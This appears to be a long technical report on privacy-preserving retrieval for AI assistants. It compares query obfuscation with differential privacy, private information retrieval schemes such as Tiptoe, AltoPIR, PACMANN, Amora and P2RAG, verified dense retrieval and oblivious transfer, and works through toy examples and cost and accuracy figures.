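RemoteRAG needs a server that can compute on encrypted data. Other methods change the words of the query, so they work with an unmodified search engine. In 2026, De Faveri, Faggioli and colleagues compared several of these methods in *Privacy Preserving Information Retrieval*. For each test query, they sent 20 altered versions to a retrieval system and had a second model re-rank the results. The table gives the quality of the top ten results on a scale from 0 to 1. The unaltered queries scored 0.672.

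| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMP: add noise to each word and use the nearest word | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.581 | 0.668 |
| Mahalanobis: the same with differently shaped noise | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.426 | 0.657 |
| TEM: pick replacement words at random, favouring similar ones | 0.000 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| DP-COMET (CMP version): add noise to the whole query and pick a similar one from a public log | 0.050 | 0.687 | 0.697 | 0.697 |

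At ε = 1, every method made the search useless. At ε = 10, CMP lost about 14% of the quality and Mahalanobis about 37%. DP-COMET did slightly better than the original query, probably because it could draw on 20 sets of results.

DP-COMET's results at ε = 5 don't show that it protects privacy without hurting search quality. De Faveri and colleagues found that almost every method's altered queries became much closer in meaning to the originals as ε rose. TEM's constant score of 0.671, almost exactly that of the original queries, suggests that some of its altered queries had hardly changed. The same ε can also give quite different levels of privacy in different methods. A privacy researcher told De Faveri and colleagues in an interview that the formal value doesn't determine how much privacy a text actually gets.

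A simpler method that swaps words for related or more general ones, with no formal guarantee, scored 0.590. It loses about as much quality as CMP at ε = 10 and is easier to understand, since the user can read the altered query and judge what it reveals. But for the doctor, all of these methods have the same problem as rewording, because her search needs the drug names that expose the patient.

### Repeated searches use up the guarantee

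All these guarantees weaken with each additional query, because the ε values of independently blurred queries add up. If each of the 20 altered queries in the comparison above has an ε of 5, their combined guarantee has an ε of 100.

A provider can remove most of the noise by averaging repeated queries. If a user sends RemoteRAG the same query 100 times, each time with fresh noise of size 0.03, the noise points in random directions and mostly cancels out, so the average is only about 0.003 from the real embedding. Software can prevent this by saving the first noisy version and sending it again. That doesn't work for an AI agent, which rarely repeats a query exactly. It may ask about ritonavir and triamcinolone, then about Cushing syndrome, then about switching to raltegravir. Each of these queries needs its own noise, and each gives the provider another clue about the same patient.

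Decoys have a similar problem. If the doctor's assistant sends two searches, each with nine unrelated decoys, the provider can form 100 pairs from the two sets. Probably only one pair makes sense as a question and its follow-up. The decoys therefore need follow-ups of their own, which an agent produces when it researches each decoy in full, as in Jeong and colleagues' work. An observer can also learn more about a user over time. In Jeong and colleagues' tests without decoys, an observer typically inferred 6 to 10 of a user's traits with high accuracy from three sessions, and 12 to 14 from seven.

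Wally starts from a much stronger guarantee, but an agent's repeated searches can weaken it too. A question that takes five searches, each with a separate epoch to fetch a document, uses ten epochs, so ε rises from 0.1 to 1 and the limit from a factor of 1.11 to 2.7. After 50 such questions, ε is 50 and the limit is meaningless. This is a worst case. Asi and colleagues point out that a more careful calculation would make ε grow with roughly the square root of the number of epochs, and the server doesn't know which anonymous queries came from the same person. A clinic's 50 questions may also concern 50 different patients, in which case the total reflects the clinic's exposure more than any one patient's. That doesn't help an agent that spends a week researching Fabrikam, because every search adds to the evidence about one secret.

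Toledo and colleagues advise users to limit how often they send related queries, which is difficult for agents that get better results by searching more. An agent could instead retrieve a large batch of documents with its first query and search those for answers to its follow-up questions, since searching a local copy doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

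## Private information retrieval over a whole collection

Private information retrieval (PIR) is a protocol for fetching an item from a server without the server learning which item the user fetched. The content of the requests stays hidden however many the user makes, whereas decoys and noise still let the search provider guess at the question, and its guesses tend to improve with every search.

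The simplest way to retrieve an item privately is to download the whole collection and look the item up locally. The server doesn't learn which item was looked up, but this is rarely an option for the web or a publisher's database. More sophisticated schemes aim for the same privacy with a much smaller download.

### Two servers and four items

Suppose two companies each have a server holding the same four numbers, 5, 3, 7 and 9, which in binary are 0101, 0011, 0111 and 1001. A user wants the third number, 7. The servers combine numbers with an operation called XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. XORing the same number in twice cancels it out.

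1. The user's software flips a coin for each item and gets heads for items 1 and 4. It asks server A for the XOR of those two.
2. It adds item 3 to the list and asks server B for the XOR of items 1, 3 and 4. (If the coins had already picked item 3, it would have removed it instead.)
3. Server A returns 0101 XOR 1001 = 1100. Server B returns 1100 XOR 0111 = 1011.
4. The software XORs the two answers. Items 1 and 4 are in both, so they cancel out and leave 0111, which is 7.

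Each server sees a list that is equally likely whichever item the user wants, so no amount of computing power would help it guess which one. But if the two companies compare their lists, they will see that the lists differ only in item 3, the one the user wants. Like a relay, the scheme protects the user only while two organisations keep their records apart. *Lower Bounds for PIR with Preprocessing from Blackbox Cryptography* (Hoover, Persiano and Yeo, 2026) calls this guarantee more fragile than that of single-server PIR, because such separation is hard to obtain in practice.

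### One server and an encrypted list

With a single server, encryption replaces the second company. The user's software writes a list with a 1 in the wanted position and 0 everywhere else, here (0, 0, 1, 0). It encrypts each entry separately and sends the list. The server multiplies each item by the matching entry and adds up the results: 5×0 + 3×0 + 7×1 + 9×0 = 7. Homomorphic encryption lets the server do this without reading the entries, and the answer is also encrypted.

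A toy version of the encryption is small enough to check by hand. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 1,000, and the user's secret key is 123. To encrypt an entry, her software picks a random number a and calculates c = 123 × a + a small random error + 100 × the entry. It sends a and c, but not the key, the error or the entry.

| Stored item | Entry (secret) | a | Error (secret) | c |
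|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 417 | 1 | 292 |
| 3 | 0 | 850 | −1 | 549 |
| 7 | 1 | 236 | 2 | 130 |
| 9 | 0 | 709 | 1 | 208 |

The server cannot tell from the third row that it contains the 1. It multiplies every a by the item in its row and adds the products, which leaves 668. It does the same with every c and gets 889. The software receives these two numbers and calculates 889 − 123 × 668, which leaves 725. The nearest hundred is 700, so the item is 7.

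The extra 25 comes from the errors, which the server multiplied and added along with everything else. If they had added up to more than 50, the software would have rounded to the wrong hundred. The scheme still needs the errors, because if c contained none, the server could work out the key from a few rows with school algebra. Cryptographers believe that finding the key is infeasible when there are errors and the key is made of more than a thousand numbers instead of one.

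A list with one entry for every item would be very long for a large collection, so real systems arrange the items in a square grid. Stanford University's *Private Information Retrieval III*, a set of lecture slides, works through a grid of 16 items. The user sends four encrypted entries that select a column, receives the four items in it, and keeps one. The amount of data then grows only with the square root of the number of items. (She can't save more by putting several 1s in one list, because the server would return the sum of those items, from which she couldn't recover any of them.)

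### Why the server has to touch every item

If the server could answer a query without using a particular item, that would reveal that the user didn't want that item. The server therefore has to include every item in the calculation for every query, so its work grows in proportion to the size of the collection. An ordinary search engine is fast because it skips nearly all the items.

Better hardware has made this scan much quicker. In *VIPIR*, Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran PIR over 64 GiB of data on a single graphics chip in about 33 milliseconds. Just reading that much data from the chip's memory takes 19.7 milliseconds, so a faster program could save little more time on the same chip.

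A server can also read the collection once and answer many users' queries during the same pass. *High-Throughput Private Information Retrieval with on-CPU Accelerators* (Kim, 2026) describes AltoPIR, which does this using the matrix-multiplication units built into some recent processors. On a 1 GB database, one 16-core processor answered 2,013 queries per second, 24 times as many as the fastest comparable system. Sharing the pass doesn't reduce the number of multiplications per query, but these units do them quickly.

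### What preprocessing can save

In the toy example, the 668 depends on the stored items and the random numbers, but not on what the user wants. Everyone can safely use the same random numbers as long as each query has a new key, so the server can calculate that half of the answer once, in advance. SimplePIR does this and has each user download the result, called a hint, which can be reused for many queries. In Kim's tests, the hint for a 1 GB database was 211 MB. AltoPIR avoids the download by having the server compress its answers, and needs about 300 KB of traffic per query. In both systems, the server still has to process every item for every query.

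To go below that, the user can store more information about the collection, gathered in a way that doesn't reveal what she will ask later. Hoover and colleagues proved a limit on how much this helps. If a user stores s bits about a collection of n bits and asks a large batch of questions, each question requires on average at least the order of n/s, either in data sent or in cryptographic work by the server. For a collection of a trillion bits (125 GB) and a user who stores a million, that is roughly a million per question, ignoring constant factors. The saving is large, but gathering the stored information can require a very large download. Hua and colleagues point out that with Pacmann, the search system that follows links between similar documents, a user of a 100-million-document collection downloads 59.6 GB during setup. She then exchanges another 399 MB after every query to keep her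 stored data usable. That might suit a hospital that asks thousands of questions of a collection that rarely changes, but not one that searches the news.

The server can also do the preparation by itself. In doubly efficient PIR, it reorganises the collection once and can then answer anyone's queries without scanning all of it. This gets around the earlier argument because each piece of the reorganised data mixes information from many items, so skipping a piece doesn't rule out any particular item. Cryptographers found the first such scheme based on a standard assumption in 2023, and Lee (2025) described a simpler one based on a different assumption. Hoover and colleagues showed that a large class of designs, those that use cryptography only as a ready-made component, can't achieve doubly efficient PIR, but the 2023 scheme falls outside that class. Doubly efficient PIR is still theoretical,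 and the search systems below all scan the whole collection.

### From fetching an item to searching

Companies already use PIR for simple lookups. Apple uses it to identify callers and check for unsafe websites, and others use it to detect leaked passwords. In these cases the user's device can specify exactly what to look up. The doctor with the HIV patient doesn't know which passage she needs, so she has to search for it before she can fetch it.

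The same multiplication can also perform the search. In the earlier toy example, the doctor's query had the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). If her software encrypts each of the three numbers separately, the server can multiply its whole table of passage embeddings by the encrypted query without decrypting it. The server returns the resulting inner products as three encrypted scores. Her software decrypts them as 0.96, 0.64 and 0.36 and selects the first passage, which has the highest score. It then fetches that passage with ordinary PIR, by sending an encrypted (1, 0, 0). The server handles the query, the scores and the choice only in encrypted form.

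### Tiptoe

Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues (2023), in *Private Web Search with Tiptoe*, were the first to make this work at close to the scale of the web. Tiptoe searched 360 million web pages on 45 servers. Each query took 2.7 seconds, used 56.9 MiB of data and 145 core-seconds of computing (a core-second is one processor core working for one second), and cost about $0.003. Henzinger and colleagues estimated that the best earlier system would have needed more than 900,000 core-seconds and $4 for the same search.

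Part of that speed comes from work done before the user types anything. Her device prepares a single-use token, which accounts for 42.2 MiB of the data and takes the device 38 seconds to compute. It can stockpile tokens, but they expire when the collection changes.

A search over 360 million pages produces 360 million scores, far too many to send back. Tiptoe therefore returns scores for only one cluster of similar pages, which the user's device chooses. To hide its choice, the device sends one encrypted block for every cluster. The block for the chosen cluster holds the query's embedding, and all the others hold zeros. The server scores every page against the block for that page's cluster, then adds up the scores of the first page in every cluster, the second page in every cluster, and so on. Pages in the other clusters score zero, so each sum equals the score of a page in the chosen cluster.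 The server still scores all 360 million pages, but it returns only about 50,000 numbers.

On a test set of real Bing queries, Tiptoe picked the cluster containing the best page only about 35% of the time. When it picked the wrong cluster, that page couldn't appear in the results. Searching several clusters would help, as it does in ordinary search, but each additional cluster adds substantially to Tiptoe's overhead.

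Henzinger and colleagues report that Tiptoe placed the best result at position 7.7 on average, compared with 2.3 for a leading search method without privacy and 6.7 for tf-idf, a decades-old keyword formula. These figures appear to be converted from the quality score used earlier to compare Wally with Tiptoe, so they aren't plain averages of position. A position of 7.7 corresponds to a score of about 0.13 (1 divided by 7.7). Without the clusters and other shortcuts, the score would have been about 0.33. The clusters account for nearly all of that difference, and the encryption barely affected the score.

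Tiptoe also does badly on exact strings such as phone numbers, addresses and uncommon names, because embeddings capture the general meaning of a text better than its exact wording. It handles "knee pain" well but not "123 Main Street, New York". That could be a problem for a doctor whose search depends on a specific drug name. Henzinger and colleagues suggest adding a separate private lookup for each common type of string.

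### What has improved since Tiptoe

The scan has become far cheaper. Tiptoe's whole index takes up 48 GiB, less than VIPIR scanned on one graphics chip, so a similar system today might not need anything like 45 servers. (Tiptoe's calculation differs somewhat from a plain PIR fetch, so the comparison is rough.)

In AltoPIR, Kim divided 21 million Wikipedia passages into about 262,000 small clusters. The user's device uses PIR to fetch the full text of the cluster closest to the question and ranks its passages, and a language model reads the best five. When 64 questions arrived at once, the model began answering after 1.1 seconds, compared with 13 to 15 seconds using earlier PIR systems, which makes it fast enough for conversation. But the device still fetches only one cluster, so as with Tiptoe, it can miss the best passage if that passage is in another cluster.

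Scoring every passage and returning every score would avoid the problem. This is impractical for the web but feasible for collections of up to a million passages, which include many of the specialist references that doctors and lawyers use.

### Checking that the server hasn't cheated

Tiptoe keeps the query secret even from a malicious server, but it can't guarantee that the results are right. In September 2026, Tremblay Thibault, Killijian and colleagues, in *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval Against Malicious Service Providers*, described a protocol that hides the query and also detects altered or missing results:

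1. The server publishes a short digital fingerprint of all its passages and another of their embeddings. It does this once, and again only when the collection changes.
2. The user's software sends the encrypted embedding of the query. The server returns an encrypted score for every passage, along with a proof that it calculated them from the embeddings it fingerprinted.
3. The software checks the proof, then decrypts the scores and picks the best passage.
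4. It requests that passage with an encrypted list containing a single 1. The server returns the encrypted passage with another proof, which the software checks before decrypting.

The order matters because in some encrypted protocols, a server can deliberately corrupt an answer and learn something about the secret data from whether the user's software gives up or tries again. Here the software's reaction depends only on whether the proof is valid, which the server already knows.

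A valid proof shows only that the passage came from the fingerprinted collection. The proof would still pass if the publisher had put a false statement in the collection before making the fingerprint. Tremblay Thibault and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to vouch for the fingerprint. Once they have, the user's software will detect if anyone adds a passage with hidden instructions for the AI model.

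The protocol's main drawback is that it is slow. Tremblay Thibault and colleagues measured it on a 48-core server that rents for $7.20 an hour. The figures in the clinical reference and PubMed rows are their estimates, except for the dollar costs, which are the estimated times multiplied by the same hourly price.

| Collection | Passages | Server time per search | Cost per search |
|---|---|---|---|
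| Small test collection | 7,510 | 2.5 seconds | $0.005 |
| Medium-sized collection | 100,000 | 34 seconds | $0.07 |
| Clinical reference the size of UpToDate | 200,000–500,000 | 1–3 minutes | $0.12–$0.36 |
| Large collection | 1 million | 5.4 minutes | $0.65 |
| PubMed | Over 40 million | 4–6 hours | $29–$43 |

UpToDate is a reference work that many doctors consult first, and PubMed is a database of the medical research it draws on. At a million passages, the user's computer also needs up to 1.7 minutes on a single core, mostly to decrypt and compare a million scores. Tremblay Thibault and colleagues have in mind questions that can wait, such as a literature request to a medical librarian or preparation for a meeting about a cancer patient's treatment. They consider private search of PubMed too slow even for those.

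The proofs take nearly all of the time. On the small test collection, encrypted scoring took 15 milliseconds without a proof and 1.18 seconds with one, so proving honest computation made it about 77 times slower. If that ratio held for larger collections, a hospital willing to assume an honest-but-curious publisher could search a clinical reference in a second or two. The hospital already relies on the publisher for the content of the reference, so it might reasonably skip the proof unless it was worried about an intruder in the publisher's system.

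Fetching several passages takes hardly any longer than fetching one, because the server can prove all the answers together. The user's software picks random weights, and the server proves that the weighted sum of its answers is correct. If any answer were wrong, the sum would almost certainly be wrong too.

### Three bits per number

The protocol gets some of its speed from rounding the embeddings very coarsely. An ordinary embedding stores each number to several decimal places, but the protocol uses three bits, so each number can only be a whole number from −3 to 3.

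Rounding the embeddings helps keep the encryption errors within their limit. In the toy example, the errors added up to 25 and had to stay below 50. Larger numbers in the embeddings multiply the errors more, and they also produce larger scores, which leave less space between possible answers. Each extra bit in the embeddings therefore uses up three bits of the room for errors, and making more room requires larger and slower encryption.

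Rounding this coarsely works only with the right scale. In several common embedding models, one of the thousand or so numbers is far larger than the rest. If the software sets the scale by that number, most of the others round to nearly zero. With one model (BGE), the search then kept only 73% to 77% of its quality. Tremblay Thibault and colleagues cut off the largest 1% of values instead, and the search kept 97% to 99%.

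They then tested whether answers from phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, got worse. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with no passages, with the top five passages found using three-bit BGE embeddings, with the top five found using ordinary embeddings, and with relevant passages that people had already picked out.

| Test | No retrieval | Three-bit search | Ordinary search | Hand-picked passages |
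|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 18.7% | 64.3% | 63.3% | 68.0% |
| General questions (Natural Questions) | 31.3% | 62.3% | 64.3% | 74.0% |
| Checking scientific claims (SciFact) | 58.5% | 70.7% | 73.4% | 81.4% |

Three-bit search lowered accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points compared with ordinary search, and none of the differences in the table was statistically significant. Going without retrieval lowered accuracy by 15 to 45 points. On this evidence, a hospital would lose far more accuracy by turning search off than by making it private, though the gap may be smaller for current models because a stronger model would know more of the answers unaided.

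However, when Tremblay Thibault and colleagues split the SciFact documents into short passages, as the protocol requires, three-bit search with BGE lost a significant 4.3 points. An embedding model trained to tolerate rounding did better. Two-bit embeddings would cut the server's time by up to 45%, but accuracy fell significantly in 20 of 32 combinations of language model, test and embedding model.

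### What an agent's searches add up to

These figures are for one search, and AI systems usually make several. The table below multiplies the time per search by the lowest and highest average number of searches per prompt that Amani and colleagues found, 1.8 for Claude and 4.6 for Grok. It assumes the searches run one after another.

| System and collection | One search | 1.8 searches | 4.6 searches |
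|---|---|---|---|
| Tiptoe, 360 million web pages | 2.7 seconds | 5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Verified search, clinical reference | 1–3 minutes | 2–5 minutes | 5–14 minutes |
| Verified search, 1 million passages | 5.4 minutes | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Verified search, PubMed | 4–6 hours | 7–11 hours | 18–28 hours |

For 4.6 searches, Tiptoe would also use about 260 MiB of data, and the device would first have to compute for nearly three minutes to prepare the tokens. With a million passages, the verified protocol would cost about $3 per prompt.

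An agent could save time by sending several queries at once, since the server should be able to prove those answers together too. But the most useful searches often depend on earlier results. The doctor's assistant has to find that ritonavir is the likely cause before it can look up how to replace it. For agents that search this way, fetching more passages per search is better than searching more often, because extra passages add little to the wait.

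A doctor who asks for a researched answer by the afternoon could accept a 14-minute wait. A doctor with the patient in the room would need either AltoPIR, which is faster but has weaker search, or a method that needs much less computation but reveals the query's broad topic to the provider.

### What PIR leaves visible

PIR hides the content of a user's search, but not the fact that she is searching. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that Tiptoe doesn't hide when a user searches or how many searches she makes. The provider also sees her account and internet address unless she uses a relay. If a clinic sends five private searches in a burst at 10:02 every time a certain patient visits, the provider can tell that the visits raise difficult questions, though not what the questions are.

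Software can hide how many searches it needs by always sending the same number and adding random ones when it needs fewer. In Kim's test of private checks for unsafe links, the device sends six requests for every link, however many it needs. An assistant that always made five searches would hide how complicated the question was, but would have to run all five even when one was enough.

The choice of collection can also reveal the topic. If the doctor runs a private search on a database that covers only HIV drug interactions, the provider can tell that her query concerns HIV without reading it. A large general reference protects her better, but scanning it takes more computation.

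Tiptoe returns web addresses rather than pages, so opening a result exposes the visit just as it does after an ordinary search. The protocol by Tremblay Thibault and colleagues avoids this by fetching the passage from the same server, as AltoPIR does. This works when the provider stores the full text, as the publisher of a clinical reference does. A web search engine would also have to store copies of the pages and serve them privately.

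PIR also does not hide anything from the model provider, so Tremblay Thibault and colleagues assume that the user either runs the embedding and language models herself or trusts whoever runs them.

### Why search engines don't offer it

Cost is one obstacle to searching a whole collection privately. Educated Guesswork's *Maybe someday we'll actually be able to search the Web privately*, a blog post about the private search system Tiptoe, estimates that a version covering as many pages as Google would cost about $0.10 per query at Amazon's list prices, compared with an outside estimate of $0.002 for an ordinary Google search. The post adds that this 50-fold gap is probably overstated, because Google doesn't pay list prices. Faster private information retrieval since then should have narrowed the gap further.

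But a search engine would have little to gain even if private search cost the same. Readable queries are valuable to it. *Private Web Search with Tiptoe* (Liu, 2026), a set of notes from a lecture on the system, lists several uses for them, including selling information derived from them and training models on them. Private search also makes it harder to add features such as definitions, information boxes and related questions, because each one needs its own private protocol. And few customers insist on cryptographic privacy. Educated Guesswork observes that people have been quite willing to tell a computer their deepest secrets.

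Private search could still carry relevant advertising. Henzinger and colleagues point out that a user's device could fetch adverts in the same way that it fetches results, without the search engine learning the topic. The user would lose that privacy by clicking on an advert.

Hospitals pay the publisher of a clinical reference for access, so it depends less on what it can learn from their queries, and it could charge more for a private service. That service would still be expensive to run. UpToDate reaches more than three million clinicians, according to its publisher. If each clinician made one verified search a day, and each search took one to three minutes of server time, the publisher would need between 2,000 and 6,000 servers running around the clock. Without the proofs, it would need fewer than 100 if the 77-fold saving held at that scale.

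## Encrypted search over a shortlist

Most of the computation in a fully private search is on passages unrelated to the question. When the doctor asks about ritonavir, the server also has to score every passage about sprained ankles. Several newer systems narrow the search first, so they run the slow cryptographic computation on a few hundred or a few thousand candidates instead of millions.

Searching only a shortlist reduces the amount of computation, but the search may miss the best passage, the provider may learn roughly what the question is about, or the user's computer may have to do much of the work.

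### Downloading a whole cluster

The simplest design is PIR-RAG, by Wang and colleagues. The user's software finds the cluster of documents closest to the query, downloads that whole cluster through PIR and ranks the documents itself. This suits an AI assistant because one request is enough to find and retrieve the text. Tiptoe returns only web addresses, so reading five pages privately would take five more private requests.

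The shortlist doesn't reduce the server's work, since the server still has to include every cluster in its calculation. On 5,000 documents from MS MARCO, a standard collection for testing search engines, a search took 16.84 seconds and scored 0.799 for ranking quality, where 1 is perfect. A graph-based search that Wang and colleagues built for comparison scored 0.901 in 12.99 seconds, but that time excludes fetching the text.

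The download is the bigger problem. It reached 474 MB in a scaling test that appears to have stopped at 5,000 documents, or about 95 KB per document. A typical web page has much less text than that, so the user could probably download the whole collection using less data and reveal just as little. The idea works better with small clusters and faster cryptography, as in Kim's AltoPIR, which searched 21 million passages this way in about a second.

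### Walking through a graph

Zhou, Shi and Fanti (2025), in *PACMANN*, replaced the clusters with a graph. Their server links each passage to 32 others, most of them close to it in meaning. The user's computer then does the searching:

1. It keeps a random sample of passages from the setup stage, and starts from the ones closest to the query.
2. It fetches the embeddings of their neighbours through PIR, along with the list of passages that each neighbour links to.
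3. It moves to the closest passages it has found so far and repeats the previous step for a fixed number of rounds.

The server can't see the route because every fetch is private. But a search fetches hundreds or thousands of items, and ordinary PIR would have to scan the collection for each one. Zhou and colleagues estimated that the scans would take about 90 seconds for 10 million items, compared with 1.5 seconds for their method, which relies on data the user prepares in advance.

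The four numbers from the earlier PIR example, 5, 3, 7 and 9, show how the preparation helps. During setup, the user's computer downloads all four but keeps only some sums and a few single items. Suppose it keeps the sum of items 2 and 3, which is 10, and item 4, which is 9. Later the user needs item 3. If the computer requested only item 2 and subtracted it from 10, the request would reveal that item 2 wasn't the one the user needed. So the computer replaces item 3 with item 4 and requests the sum of items 2 and 4. The server returns 12, and the computer calculates 10 − 12 + 9 = 7.

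To the server, items 2 and 4 look like a random pair. In a collection of 100 million items, each sum covers about 10,000, so the server adds up that many per request instead of processing the whole collection.

However, the preparation requires large data transfers. For 100 million vectors, it accounts for the 59.6 GB setup download mentioned earlier and the 399 MB exchanged after every search to replace the sums that the search used. The user's computer also has to store 2.9 GB of data. Zhou and colleagues report a search time of 3.0 seconds, which includes computation and a delay of 50 milliseconds per round but not the time to transfer the data. At 100 megabits per second, the setup would take about 80 minutes and the exchange after each search would take 32 seconds. An assistant that made five searches for one question would transfer about 2 GB.

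Those 100 million vectors described images. On 3.2 million text documents, setup took 2.7 GB, upkeep took 60.1 MB and a search took 1.1 seconds. PACMANN found the most relevant document for about 63% of the questions, compared with 29% for a cluster search like Tiptoe's, and reached about 90% of the quality of a leading non-private search method.

PACMANN doesn't easily handle changes to the collection, and every user has to download the whole index. It therefore suits a stable public collection and users with fast connections. A publisher that sells access to its documents would probably not agree to it.

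*Amora* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) removed most of the traffic. It groups closely linked passages, and one encrypted request returns the query's score against every passage in a group. On 8.8 million text passages, Amora used 7.45 MB of data per search, compared with 404.78 MB for PACMANN on the same machine, and its ranking was slightly better. Its setup download was 82% to 98% smaller, depending on the collection.

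In exchange, Amora's server has to scan the index in every round. Amora was still faster than PACMANN on four of the five test collections because it needed fewer rounds. The exception was the collection of 8.8 million text passages, where a search took about 1.8 seconds.

### Splitting every number between two servers

*P2RAG* (Ming, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids encrypted scoring by dividing the data between two servers. It scores every document rather than a shortlist, but it also aims to reduce the computation that private search requires.

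The search relies on secret sharing, which splits a number into two parts that reveal nothing separately. In a toy version, 7 could be split into 52 and 55, which add up to 107 and leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 100. A server that holds only the 52 can't rule out any original number. The document owner splits the document embeddings this way, and the user splits the query embedding. The servers then compute a split score for every document, using random numbers that a trusted dealer gave them in advance.

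Next, the user has to find the best documents. Sorting split numbers is slow because the servers must exchange messages for every comparison, so P²RAG narrows the results down by repeated guessing:

1. The user sends a hidden threshold, and the servers return the number of documents that score above it.
2. If she wants 16 documents and the count is 60,000, her software raises the threshold. If the count is 3, it lowers it.
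3. After a fixed number of rounds, the servers tell her which documents passed, and she fetches their text through PIR.

With 131,072 documents and 16 results, this takes 13 rounds of guessing and a final round for the results. The number of rounds has to be fixed because stopping early would reveal information to the servers about how many documents resemble the query.

To search about a million documents, P²RAG's servers computed for 6.9 seconds, 11 times as long as an unprotected search takes. They exchanged 335.5 MB with each other and about 17 MB with the user. With one server in Singapore and the other in Hong Kong, the communication would add 7.2 seconds. In a test on 171,332 documents, P²RAG returned the same results as an ordinary search. Unusually, asking for more results makes the search faster, because the guessing can stop sooner.

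The two servers must never pool their data, and the dealer must be trustworthy too. Ming and colleagues suggest that the owner of the documents could act as the dealer, which makes sense for a hospital that stores its own records with two cloud companies. This arrangement would be dangerous for a doctor searching a publisher's collection, because a publisher that was the dealer and also ran one of the servers would know the random numbers that hide her query and could remove them.

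### A noisy code and an encrypted ranking

The system that Hua and colleagues built is designed for a publisher with a single server. Like RemoteRAG, it uses a blurred query to draw up a shortlist and an encrypted one to rank it, but it also limits how many documents the user can read. A search by the doctor would go as follows:

1. Her computer turns the query into a code of 256 bits, using a model trained to give similar codes to questions and the passages that answer them. It adds random noise before rounding each number to a 0 or 1, and sends the noisy code to the publisher.
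2. The publisher's server compares this with the code of every passage and selects those with the fewest differing bits, perhaps 2,000 of them. No encryption is involved, so comparing a million codes takes under 3 milliseconds.
3. Meanwhile, her computer calculates an ordinary embedding of the query, without noise. It rounds the numbers to whole numbers from −127 to 127, encrypts them and sends them.
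4. The server scores the 2,000 candidates against the encrypted embedding and returns the encrypted scores. It also sends the text of all 2,000 passages, each locked with its own key.
5. Her computer decrypts the scores and picks the best ten passages.
6. It obtains the keys to those ten by oblivious transfer, which hides her choice from the publisher, and unlocks them.

Hua and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Who made the poppies at Tower of London?" The three passages whose codes were closest to the noisy code came from articles on 10 Downing Street, Anzac Day and the Eiffel Tower. The passage naming the artist, Paul Cummins, was 1,439th on a shortlist of 3,000. The encrypted ranking moved it to fifth, so it was among the ten that the user could open.

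The example also shows what the publisher can still learn. None of the top three passages answers the question, but together they suggest London, poppies and a tower.

### How oblivious transfer works

Oblivious transfer hides the user's choice from the sender, and it also keeps her from seeing the items she didn't choose. A worked example can reuse the small numbers from the earlier blind-signature example. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 33, and the publisher knows a secret power, 7, that undoes raising a number to the power 3.

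Suppose the publisher has two keys, 4 and 9, and the doctor wants the second.

- The publisher sends her two random numbers, 10 for the first key and 6 for the second.
- She picks a secret number, 2, and raises it to the power 3 to get 8. She adds this to the publisher's second number, 6, and sends back the total, 14.
- The publisher doesn't know which of its numbers she used, so it tries both. It calculates (14 − 10)⁷, which leaves 16, and (14 − 6)⁷, which leaves 2.
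- It adds these results to the two keys and sends her 4 + 16 = 20 and 9 + 2 = 11.
- She subtracts her secret number from the second and gets 11 − 2 = 9, the key she wanted.

One of the publisher's two results was her secret number, but the publisher can't tell which. She can't recover the first key either, because she would need the 16, and calculating it takes the secret power. (With numbers this small she could find that power by trial and error, but real systems use far larger ones.)

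Hua and colleagues use a faster method that lets the user choose one key from thousands, and they run it once for each passage the user may open. Even a user who breaks the rules gets at most ten keys per search, so the publisher can score thousands of candidates without giving away more than the user has paid for.

The user learns the scores of all 2,000 candidates. After enough searches, she could use them to work out the publisher's embeddings, so the publisher has to limit how often each account can search. This limit makes the system hard to combine with a relay that hides who is asking.

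### Speed and answer quality

Hua and colleagues tested the system on 2.68 million passages with Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized open model. With 2,000 candidates and ε set to 64, the protection added 0.38 seconds, or 6.5%, to the time for a 128-token answer. The search kept 99.4% of the quality of an unprotected search, averaged over three collections and two embedding models. On the 2.68 million passages alone, with the embedding model used for the timing, it kept 98.8%.

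The noise accounts for much of the overhead. Without it, 500 candidates were enough to keep about 99% or more of the search quality on all five collections tested.

Protecting the search barely changed the answers. On 500 general-knowledge questions, with 3,000 candidates, the model gave an exactly correct answer 50.0% of the time with either protected or ordinary search. A looser score, which gives credit for partly matching words, was 62.9 with protection and 63.1 without.

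The timing assumes a powerful server with 128 processor threads and a connection of 10 gigabits per second. At 100 megabits per second, a protected search with 2,000 candidates took 0.83 seconds. A slower server matters more, since cutting the server from 128 threads to 16 raised the time for 10,000 candidates from 1.7 to 5.4 seconds.

The 6.5% also depends on the length of the answer. In a test with 500 candidates, the protection added 2.1% to the response time for a 128-token answer but 42% for a single-token one. An agent often writes only a short query between searches, which makes the delay more noticeable. Still, five searches in a row would add only about two seconds on the fast connection and four on the slower one.

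### What the guarantee rules out

The noisy code has a form of metric differential privacy. Hua and colleagues define ε for two clear-cut codes that differ by one bit, the smallest possible difference. At ε = 64, the publisher may be up to exp(64), or about 6 × 10²⁷, times as likely to see a given code from one query as from the other. If the publisher first thought the two queries equally likely, the guarantee would allow it to become practically certain which one the doctor had sent.

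The exponent doubles to 128 for queries whose codes differ in four bits. As with the other noise methods, the exponent adds up over successive searches.

More noise would strengthen the guarantee, but the search loses most of its quality before the guarantee becomes useful. At ε = 8, the limit is exp(8), or about 3,000, which allows the publisher to become 99.97% certain. At that setting, the search on the 2.68 million passages kept only 18% of its quality with 3,000 candidates. A longer shortlist helps at intermediate settings. With ε = 32 and 10,000 candidates, the search kept 98% of its quality and took 3.9 seconds at 100 megabits per second, but the limit was still exp(32), or about 79 trillion.

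The protection therefore depends on how well real attacks work. Hua and colleagues tried several attacks on ordinary embeddings, codes without noise and noisy codes. Except in the first row, the scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1, and higher numbers mean more leakage.

| What the attacker tries to recover | Ordinary embedding | Code without noise | Noisy code, ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text close in meaning to the original | 92% of cases | 59% of cases | 25% of cases |
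| The original words | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| The topic of a news story, out of four | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
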